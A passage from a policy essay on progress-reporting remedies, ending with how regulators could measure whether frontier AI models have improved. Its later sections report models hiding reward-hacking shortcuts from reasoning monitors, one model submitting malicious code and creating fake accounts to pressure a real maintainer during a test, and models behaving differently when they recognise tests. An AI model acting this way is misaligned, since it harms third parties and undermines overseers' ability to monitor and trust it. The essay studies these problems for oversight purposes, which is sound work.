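X's complaint about the FTC's demands for information deserves more attention. The order lets FTC staff send letters with questions that X must answer within 14 days, under penalty of perjury. X says it has received more than 200 of these letters since Musk took over, and that some were about views people expressed on the platform and had little to do with privacy. An agency needs this power to investigate a doubtful report, but an order could limit the questions to the failure it is meant to fix.

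The FTC (2026) invited comments on X's petition until 2 July. Twelve states led by Iowa supported it, while privacy groups opposed it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Three senators also objected, warning in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that X's reasoning would let any company escape an order by changing its name. This is somewhat unfair, since X also changed its owner and most of its senior managers, but a buyer normally takes on a company's legal duties along with its assets.

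The FTC was preparing its decision in July (Swift, 2026, *US FTC fields ideologically charged comments for X privacy petition*). It does not appear to have announced one by early December, so the 2022 order seems to remain in force.

### Rite Aid and the ban on facial recognition

The FTC chose a different design in December 2023 for Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers as a result.

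The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. To use a similar automated system after that, it would first have to test the system's accuracy, assess the risks to customers and put controls in place. It would also have to repeat the tests regularly and stop using the system if it could not control the risks.

Under DeepSeek's commitments, the chatbot stays available while the company works on it, so slow progress hurts users. Rite Aid could not use its system while it worked on the fault, so delay hurt the company. The agency also did not have to prove that Rite Aid had improved too little, because Rite Aid had to do the testing before it could use the system again.

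Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so nobody will find out whether the conditions for return would have worked. A ban with such conditions also suits some products better than others. A pharmacy can sell medicine without facial recognition, but banning Hearth's chatbot would take away its good answers along with the bad ones. The agency could instead make Hearth switch off case citations until the chatbot passed a test, and let the chatbot keep answering simpler questions in the meantime.

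### False reports, broken promises and honest failure

A company can deserve punishment for lying about its progress even if it owed no particular result. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions, including about Facebook's outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). The next month a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*), five times the FTC's 2019 penalty. Meta lied in public statements, not in reports required by an order, but the award suggests how costly it can be for a company to lie about its own safeguards.

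The Facebook and Twitter penalties also concerned alleged deception, in breach of earlier orders. Microsoft broke a promise in Europe, apparently by mistake. None of the three cases involved an honest but failed attempt at a difficult technical improvement.

None of these cases shows how an agency or a court would treat a company that reported truthfully, worked hard and still missed a target. Microsoft's American judgments came closest, because writing usable documentation proved much harder than expected. Microsoft had to accept more years of supervision and lost some royalties, but the judge did not fine it for the delay. Meta's published results met all of its housing targets, and DeepSeek has no target to miss.

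The case for punishing a company that misses a target despite trying is that an agency can rarely tell how hard the company tried. If effort were always an excuse, a duty to meet the target would become a duty only to try. But a large fine for an honest miss would make companies insist on easy targets, or tempt them to hide bad results.

Suppose Hearth finds in June that its rate is 4.5%, above the 3% limit. If it reports this, it gets one extension but must offer the chatbot free until it meets the limit, which costs it $200,000. It could instead report a rate of 2.8%, with a one-in-four chance that the checker would catch the lie. On average, lying would be cheaper for Hearth unless getting caught cost it more than $800,000.

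The fine for a false report therefore has to be several times what a company loses by admitting that it missed a target, and higher still if the checker is weak. Even the Italian maximum of €10 million might not deter a large AI company that would lose €5 million by telling the truth, since it could expect to gain from lying if its chance of being caught were below 50%.

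## Whether reporting duties change conduct

The threat of a large fine can make a company report honestly, but the company may still have no improvement to report. Economists and legal scholars have theories about when a duty to plan or report makes a company behave better, and researchers have tested the effects of such duties at thousands of factories and employers.

### What a company will pay to avoid a penalty

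Suppose a company cares only about money and knows how to fix a fault. It will do so if

C < qP

C is the cost of the fix, P is the penalty for leaving the fault in place, and q is the chance that the company will have to pay the penalty. Suppose P is €10 million, the most that the AGCM can fine DeepSeek for breaking its commitments. If q is 0.1, the company will spend up to €1 million on the fix. If regular reports and a good checker raise q to 0.6, it will spend up to €6 million. Raising P to €60 million while q stayed at 0.1 would have the same effect, but legislation usually caps the fine, so an agency has more control over q.

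The extra reporting changes the company's decision only for fixes that cost between €1 million and €6 million. The company would have paid for a cheaper fix anyway, and it will still accept the risk rather than pay for a more expensive one.

If the remedy sets no target, a company that improves nothing has broken no promise and can't be fined for it. Raising the fine from €10 million to €100 million therefore gives the company no more reason to improve. At most, the fine gives it a reason to file its report and take any steps the order lists.

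Bad publicity can partly replace a legal penalty. If a published report of no progress has a 50% chance of costing the company €4 million in lost business, the company will spend up to €2 million to avoid such a report. The condition then becomes C < qP + rR, where R is the lost business and r is the chance of losing it. A confidential report to a regulator leaves r close to zero.

Evidence from pollution enforcement supports the emphasis on penalties. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine increased compliance much more than an additional inspection did, and they detected no effect from sanctions other than fines. Companies probably worry about an inspection only if a fine is likely to follow.

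Reporting can also make enforcement cheaper. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, argue that when offenders report themselves, the agency does not need to detect them, and they face a known penalty instead of the risk of a larger one. Suppose an agency catches one offender in ten and fines those it catches €10 million each. An offender who stays silent loses €1 million on average. If the agency fines anyone who confesses €900,000 instead, the offender should confess. The deterrent is almost as strong as before, and the agency can concentrate on the offenders who stay silent.

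The agency must still catch some of the offenders who stay silent, or nobody will confess. The company must also know what it has to confess. Hearth can only find out how often its chatbot invents cases by testing it, and a penalty that depends on the result gives Hearth a reason not to test. An order should therefore require the test as well as the report.

### How a duty to plan could help

In the model, the company already knows how to fix the fault and what the fix would cost. Companies often do not know this, and in the more optimistic theories, reporting is a way for them to find out.

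The legal scholars Charles Sabel and William Simon made this case for court orders that reform public institutions such as prisons and schools. They favour orders that set provisional goals, make the institution measure its results and revise the goals as everyone learns what works. Microsoft's documentation duty developed in roughly this way, since both sides decided to start again with a different method because of the record of failed corrections.

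Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made a related argument about what they call management-based regulation, which requires a company to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them. It leaves the choice of result and method to the people who know most about the risks and possible solutions.

A company might not do this planning voluntarily, even if it could profit from it. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, explain that looking for improvements costs money and the likely benefit may be too small to justify the search. Suppose Hearth would have to spend $50,000 to look for a cheap way to prevent invented cases, with an even chance of finding one that saves it $80,000 in refunds. The search would save only $40,000 on average, so Hearth would not do it voluntarily. If an order requires the search, Hearth has to spend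 the $50,000 anyway and will adopt a money-saving method if it finds one, so the agency can get an improvement without setting a target.

### How paperwork can replace improvement

The sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that organisations respond to laws by creating "symbolic structures", such as policies and compliance offices, to show that they are making an effort. These structures make an organisation look legitimate whether or not they work. Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, applies the idea to privacy law, arguing that policies, impact assessments and audit records can take the place of protecting people's data. PwC's favourable opinion of Facebook's privacy programme is a likely example of this.

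An Australian survey found a similar pattern in competition and consumer law. Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, asked 999 of the country's largest businesses 21 yes-or-no questions about their compliance systems. Almost half had a quarter or less of the elements the survey asked about, and only 6.3% had more than three quarters.

| Element | Businesses that had it |
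|---|---|
| A clear system for handling customer complaints | 91% |
| A written policy on complying with the law | 45% |
| Regular compliance reports from managers | 26% |
| Compliance measures in the corporate plan | 20% |
| Compliance measures for individual employees | 13% |
| Disciplined an employee for a breach in the past five years | 12% |

Businesses were much more likely to have written a policy than to have measured whether it worked. A lawyer interviewed for the research said of such clients, "They don't ask for audits." The threat of enforcement was also small. In 2003–04 the Australian competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court. Many of the complaints may have been groundless, but a business could reasonably assume that its chance of being investigated or taken to court was low.

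A cartel of fire sprinkler installers shows how little a training programme can achieve. In late 1995 a lawyer for one of the companies, Tyco, trained its Brisbane managers in competition law. One manager who had been going to the cartel's meetings missed the training and kept going to the meetings until May 1997. The managers who attended the training told the lawyer nothing about what they had been doing.

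Parker and Nielsen nevertheless think the ACCC should keep promoting compliance systems. Businesses it had investigated in the previous six years had more extensive systems, except for complaints handling, which almost all businesses had. Those required to set up or improve a system at the end of the investigation were also more likely to measure compliance and discipline staff. The requirement therefore seems to have made a difference to the elements that businesses were least willing to adopt on their own.

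The survey relies on what businesses said about themselves at a single time, and the investigated businesses may have differed from the others in ways it did not capture. Businesses with more formal compliance systems generally managed compliance better day to day, but that link was weaker for measurement and discipline.

Courts can sometimes detect a weak compliance programme through cross-examination, but this is an expensive way to check a report. When the ACCC sued Wizard, a mortgage company, Wizard's letters and witnesses gave the judge the impression that it had a formal compliance programme with a full-time officer. Cross-examination revealed that compliance was only part of that person's job, and Wizard never produced the document that supposedly set out the programme.

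### Pollution plans in American factories

In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution. Coglianese and Nash, describing an earlier presentation of this research, put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals.

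Factories nationwide already had to report their releases of listed chemicals to a public federal database, so the comparison mainly shows what planning adds to reporting. The study covers many factories and has a comparison group, which makes it much better evidence than one company's figures from before and after an order. However, the factories supplied the data themselves, and states that passed planning laws may have differed in other ways, such as inspecting factories more often.

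The effect of planning could fade over time, because a factory that has already made its cheap improvements has fewer left to find. But some participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise expected the largest gains later, when the information reached engineers designing a new product or production process.

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003. They found that state pollution-prevention programmes, which ranged from free advice to penalties for failing to report, reduced a factory's annual releases by 11–15%. Filing fees and penalties for not reporting affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. This fits the model, because a penalty gives a factory little reason to act if nobody can check what it releases.

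Another programme, 33/50, had a baseline, targets and dates but no penalty. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited more than 5,000 companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, compared with 1988. Releases had fallen by more than half by 1994. But the Clean Air Act also regulated all 17 chemicals, and Bui and Kapon report that studies disagree about whether the programme itself had an effect. Innes and Sam (2008) found that companies made voluntary cuts partly to avoid enforcement, boycotts and stricter regulation, but found no sign that they did so to attract environmentally minded customers. If that is typical, companies are motivated more by fear of bad publicity than by hope of good publicity.

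A badly chosen baseline can make a programme look more successful than it was. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined an EPA programme that began in 1998 but measured progress from 1992. Jason Scott Johnston, whose study Coglianese and Nash describe, found that many of the improvements had happened before the programme started. An agency would make the same mistake if it credited an order issued in 2026 with all of a chatbot's improvement since 2022.

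Public goals can also work by changing what the agency does. In Boston, the EPA set a goal of cleaning up the Charles River, and water quality improved significantly. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson argued that a major reason was that the goal led the government to focus its inspections and enforcement on the river, which would have raised q.

### Pay gaps at British employers

Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 employees have had to publish the gap between men's and women's average pay every year. An employer that fails to publish can face an unlimited fine, but there is no penalty for a gap that stays the same or gets worse. In the model, q is therefore zero for a failure to improve, and any effect must come from publicity or from what employers learn by calculating the gap. In a survey before the rule took effect, only a third of firms had ever calculated their pay gap, and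 3% had made it public.

In *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024) compared employees of firms just above and just below the 250-employee threshold for a pay transparency rule, from 2013 to 2021. They classified firms by their size in 2015, so a firm could not affect the comparison by shrinking to avoid the rule. The rule reduced the gender gap in hourly pay by 19%, or about 50p of the original £2.60.

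The gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly, leaving it 2.9% lower than it would otherwise have been, or about 46p an hour for a man earning £16. Women's pay did not change significantly. The measure therefore improved without a clear gain for the group it was meant to help, as with the levelling down that researchers found in Meta's housing advertisements. Women may still benefit if their employers now promote people more fairly, but the study does not establish that.

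The main estimate is based on people who stayed with the same employer. When Blundell and colleagues also allowed for people joining and leaving, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

*The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports an even smaller effect. Between the first and second years of publication, the gap narrowed by only 0.41 percentage points at firms with 250 to 499 employees and did not narrow at larger ones. Firm size helps reconcile the two results, because Blundell and colleagues' main comparison used only firms with 200 to 300 employees. Neither result gives much reason to expect an effect at very large companies, which include most of the leading AI developers.

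Publication probably helped, but the evidence is inconclusive. In surveys, the British public thought less of firms with large pay gaps, and the gap narrowed most at firms that had spent heavily on advertising and so presumably cared about their image. Under Austria's rule, firms give pay figures to their employees but do not publish them, and a study found no effect. But a similar rule in Denmark did narrow the gap, again by slowing the growth of men's pay.

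### Undertakings and commitments

General laws required factories and employers to plan or report. There is less evidence about promises companies make to settle a case.

The Australian National Audit Office examined 53 undertakings that companies and individuals gave to ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, between January 2012 and June 2014. ASIC had adequately monitored compliance with 83% of them. But it did not measure whether the undertakings achieved their purpose, and the auditors found that it could have been more consistent in requiring companies to report back with proof of what they had done.

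ASIC then commissioned a pilot study from the University of New South Wales on whether undertakings deter other firms in the same industry (Mondo Visione, 2018). Most of the people interviewed said that competitors' undertakings had deterred their own organisations (Taylor, 2018). This is useful evidence of deterrence, but it relies on firms' descriptions of their own motives and does not show that the firms that gave the undertakings improved. ASIC would have had plenty of material for a larger study, since it accepted 414 undertakings between July 1998 and December 2015, the period covered by *An empirical analysis of the use of enforceable undertakings*.

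The European Commission paid for a study of all 108 non-cartel antitrust decisions it took between January 2003 and December 2022. Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* summarises the study. The researchers chose 12 important cases and interviewed officials, the companies involved and others in the market. *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Arenas, 2025) lists their ratings of the cases, seven of which ended in commitments.

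| Commitments | Year | Main promise | Carried out? | Effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambus | 2009 | Cap prices | Fully | Partly |
| British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia | 2010 | Release airport slots | Partly | Partly |
| ENI | 2010 | Sell assets | Fully | Partly |
| E-books | 2012 | Change contracts | Fully | Partly |
| Deutsche Bahn | 2013 | Give rivals access to infrastructure and separate some operations | Fully | Fully |
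| Broadcom | 2020 | Remove contract clauses | Unclear | Unclear |
| Aspen | 2021 | Cap prices | Fully | Fully |

Companies fully carried out five of the seven sets of commitments, but only two were fully effective. An implementation report would therefore have been favourable in three cases where the remedy only partly worked. The most extreme example in the wider study was a 2004 order, rather than a commitment, that required Microsoft to unbundle software from Windows. Microsoft fully complied, but the researchers rated the order ineffective.

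These ratings are informed judgments, not measurements. Arenas explains that a more rigorous quantitative analysis would have limited the researchers to far fewer cases. The researchers chose the cases for their importance, so the proportions may not hold for EU commitments in general. Across the 12 cases, remedies that only regulated behaviour were less effective than those that changed a company's structure, for example by making it sell a business. A promise to improve a chatbot and report on it would belong to the less effective group.

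### From factories and payrolls to software

The studies of factories and pay are a poor guide to what a reporting duty would achieve for the hardest AI faults. An employer can narrow its pay gap by deciding to pay people differently. A factory usually has less control, but it can use less of a chemical or replace it. An AI developer cannot simply decide how often its model will hallucinate, and a higher penalty does not guarantee that a fix exists.

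They may be a better guide for simpler ones. Many participants at the conference on environmental management thought the biggest improvements required large investments, and doubted that planning alone could lead firms to make them. By analogy, a duty to plan might persuade Hearth to check each citation against a database, but probably not to pay for a new model.

The finding that penalties affected only easily monitored chemicals probably applies to software too. A developer that exaggerated its progress in reducing invented cases would risk exposure, but outsiders cannot easily see how it protects its models from theft or tests them before release. On those matters, someone with access to the company needs to check its reports.

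A developer can give every user a software fix at once, whereas a manufacturer may have to rebuild its plants one by one. Good methods could also spread quickly. Bui and Kapon found that pollution-prevention advice helped factories elsewhere in the same industry, even distant ones. But AI developers may be less willing to share what they learn, since a more reliable model is a commercial advantage. An agency could help by publishing which methods had worked.

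The effect of the duty itself would be much harder to measure. Bennear could compare thousands of factories, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and those models are improving with or without a reporting duty. It might be better to compare two similar faults in the same model when the order covers only one of them. Meta's advertisements allowed a similar comparison, because the binding targets applied to housing advertisements but not to those for jobs or credit.

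Where reporting or planning did change conduct, outsiders or regulators could usually check the figures, and companies had affordable ways to improve them. Even then, the changes were moderate. If Hearth reduced its rate of invented cases by 15%, the top of Bui and Kapon's range, the rate would fall from 8% to 6.8%. A 19% reduction, like the one in the British pay gap, would bring it to about 6.5%. An agency that wanted Hearth to reach 3% would be unwise to rely on a reporting duty without a target and a penalty for missing it.

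## Measuring whether a frontier model has improved

A target is useful only if the agency can tell whether the company has reached it. Hearth's target is fairly easy to check, because anyone can look up whether a court case exists. Failures of frontier models can be much rarer and harder to define, and some of the newest models detect when someone is testing them.

### What a progress figure must specify

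Suppose a developer promises an agency that its coding agent, which uses a frontier model to write and run software, will delete users' files without permission less often. The two sides must first agree on what counts as a failure. Overwriting a file might count as deleting it, and an instruction to "tidy up this folder" might count as permission. They can test a definition by asking two people to look for failures in the same 200 transcripts, which are records of what the agent wrote and did. If each person finds 16 failures but they agree on only eight, the definition is too loose to detect a modest improvement.

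The developer must measure the baseline before it starts changing the model, and keep the conditions the same for later measurements. An agent's behaviour depends on the version of the model, the developer's standing instructions, the tools the agent can use, how long it may reason before acting, and any filters that block dangerous requests. If the developer measured the baseline with the filters off and took later measurements with them on, the rate of harmful behaviour could fall even though the model had not changed. Adding a filter may be a good fix, but the developer should report that it added one.

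The developer should also not know all the test questions. Hearth's order lists its 2,000 questions in an annex, so Hearth could train its chatbot on the correct answers. The chatbot might then cite invented cases in 2% of its answers to those questions but in 7% of its answers to customers. A checker could detect this with a second set of questions that Hearth has never seen. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can record hidden questions as the checker asks them, so the checker should use each question in only one round.

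Keeping test questions hidden helps less when nobody is sure what to ask. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game developers' alignment tests.

### How many tests a comparison needs

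Finally, a progress figure needs a margin of error, because an unchanged model will still do better on some sets of questions than on others. Hearth's 8% baseline comes from only 2,000 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6.8% to 9.2%.

To compare two measurements, a tester first chooses how often to accept a wrong conclusion. A common choice is 5% significance and 80% power. If nothing has changed, the tester has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. If the rate really has fallen by the stated amount, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of tests in each measurement is then approximately

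n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the failure rate before the change and p₂ the rate after it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. For a fall from 10% to 8%, the square bracket is 0.09 + 0.0736 = 0.1636 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so the tester needs about 3,200 tests before the change and another 3,200 after it.

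| Fall in the failure rate | Tests per measurement |
|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 |
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 | 4.7 million |

A tester needs many tests to detect a small improvement or to measure how often a rare failure occurs. When a failure is ten times rarer, the tester needs about ten times as many tests to detect that its rate has halved.

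Asking the old and new versions the same questions can considerably reduce the number of questions needed, because neither version gets an easier set. Suppose a change fixes the answers to 3% of the questions and spoils the answers to another 1%, so the failure rate falls from 10% to 8%. About 780 questions would be enough to detect this. The checker can put fresh questions to both versions on the same day, so the developer cannot train on them in between, but this works only if the developer has kept the old version running.

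If Hearth reports 56 invented cases in 2,000 answers, its measured rate of 2.8% is below its fixed limit of 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%. The agency could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 3% only if Hearth reported no more than about 47 invented cases. Hearth's order should therefore state whether the measured rate must only be below 3% or must be low enough to give the agency that confidence.

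### Failures too rare to see

For the most dangerous failures, a tester may hope to see none. If a model fails each test with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. To show with 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than 1 in 100,000, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 474,000 tests in total to support the same claim.

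Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may not be very reassuring, because a model that has a million conversations a day would still fail about ten times a day. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the tester notices every failure. But 300 rewordings of each of 1,000 questions provide less evidence than 300,000 different questions. And if the tester notices only half of the failures, 300,000 apparently clean tests show only that the failure is rarer than 1 in 50,000.

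Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had trouble finding rare failures in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed some transcripts with internet access, and in August, a fourth incident turned up among them.

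Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This search was much more thorough, although Claude may overlook faults in its own behaviour that a person would notice.

A failure rate also depends heavily on what the tester counts. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, whereas four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate would be misleading because Claude had no opportunity to break into anything in most of those transcripts. An agency should ask how often a model failed when it had the chance to fail.

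### Tests that resemble real use

A failure rate from tests predicts the rate in real use only if the test questions resemble what users ask. Suppose Hearth's chatbot invents cases in 2% of answers about deposits and 20% of answers about unusual evictions. If deposits make up 90% of the test questions but only 60% of customers' questions, and the rest are about unusual evictions, the measured rate is 3.8% and the real rate is 9.2%.

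Tests of frontier models are usually tidier than real work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rated some of its software tasks by how "messy" they were, meaning how closely they resembled difficult work outside a test. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now out of date, but people still dispute whether test scores reflect performance on real work. Schoon reported in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (2026) that when Google released Gemini 4 with impressive test scores, some users claimed it struggled with real work, while Google stood by its performance.

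Testers can draw the test from a random sample of real requests, after removing personal details. This works for common failures such as invented court cases, but very few real users ask for help with a weapon, so testers have to write those requests themselves. The failure rate on these requests won't match the rate in real use, but testers can still use it to compare two versions of a model.

### When a new model makes the baseline obsolete

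A test can also stop being informative because the models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, then a new Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before in METR's tests. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and concluded that it would need harder ones. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models could automate AI research had also stopped distinguishing between models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

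A new model that makes almost no mistakes on an old test of failures may be safer, or the test may be too easy to reveal the mistakes it still makes. New abilities can also create new failures. For example, a chatbot that can only write text cannot delete a user's files, so its record provides no baseline for how often an agent with access to those files might delete them.

The best way to keep comparing models over time is to run the old and new models on both the old questions and a harder new set. Suppose the old model fails on 8% of the old questions and 20% of the new ones, while the new model fails on 0.2% and 10%. The old questions can no longer measure further progress, but the failure rate on the new questions has halved, and the 10% becomes the baseline for the next model.

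This requires the developer to keep the old model available, which also lets researchers run any important tests invented after its release. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, the notes a model makes before it answers. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

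### The Gemini 4 Argon finding

Developers read a model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing. During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the work. For example, it might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Models often mention such shortcuts in their reasoning, so counting the mentions seems like an easy way to measure progress.

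*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa gave this case as an example of why Google does not normally penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

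According to a passage Cheng quotes from Google's safety report, the 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common over the same period. If those signs are reliable, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A developer that reported only how often the words appeared could truthfully have told an agency that it had made excellent progress.

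The evidence comes from a small training run that was not part of any model Google released, so it does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But the mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, so the penalty is the likely cause. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake, exposing its models' reasoning to grading "quite a lot", as Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

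Meta's advertising formula had a comparable weakness, because it could improve without more people seeing an advertisement. In both cases, measuring the outcome directly is safer. A tester looking for shortcuts should examine the finished program and treat the model's reasoning as additional evidence. The developer should also disclose whether it has trained the model, deliberately or by accident, on anything the tester uses to detect failures.

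### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently because it believes it is in a test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, although AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

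AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

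Newer Claude models attacked less often in these simulations, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. A failure rate alone cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks that it believes are real and 2% of tasks that it believes are tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured failure rate is 8.4%. If a later version recognises 70% of tests but is otherwise identical, its measured rate falls to 4.4%, even though users are no safer.

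The models' awareness of being tested is increasing, at least by Anthropic's own measure. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores how strongly each transcript links that awareness to something the model chose to do. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post also criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or even in which direction.

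It is hard to guess whether a model will behave better or worse when it suspects a test. It might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, but Mythos 5 seems to have used the idea of a simulation as an excuse to attack. A developer could therefore dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model knew nobody was at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This is sensible, since the model's targets in the original incident were real.

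A tester can reduce the problem by replaying tasks from real use, which are harder to recognise as tests. The developer can also compare the test results with what its monitoring finds after release. METR (2026) relied partly on evidence from after release in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR agreed, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed.

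### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers may be unable to report a useful rate of catastrophic failures, because nobody can wait for enough of them to count. A developer can instead offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considered. It rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. One limitation it listed was that its models might recognise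 tests more often than it believed.

In October, METR published a review of this argument by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. That reassurance may not last, because the next model could be more capable.

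METR judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an agency that read only that version would have had too favourable a view of it.

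Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they did not change their conclusions before publication. That makes this review more credible, but a veto is still a serious weakness in a system of outside checks, because the public might never learn about a review that a company blocked.

METR took on this review before Anthropic agreed to give it much wider access. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). METR also had extensive private data for its review of another part of the August report, on the risk that AI could automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the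 models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's wider access did not let the public check its reasoning. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside that review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, but an agency would need to see the evidence itself, because METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

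## A remedy for frontier AI safety failures

Anthropic showed METR its evidence voluntarily. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand such evidence from companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU. It can also make a company's promises to reduce a risk legally binding, which provides a stronger legal basis for a progress-reporting remedy aimed at a frontier model than American law does.

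### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models, can offer commitments during this dialogue. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

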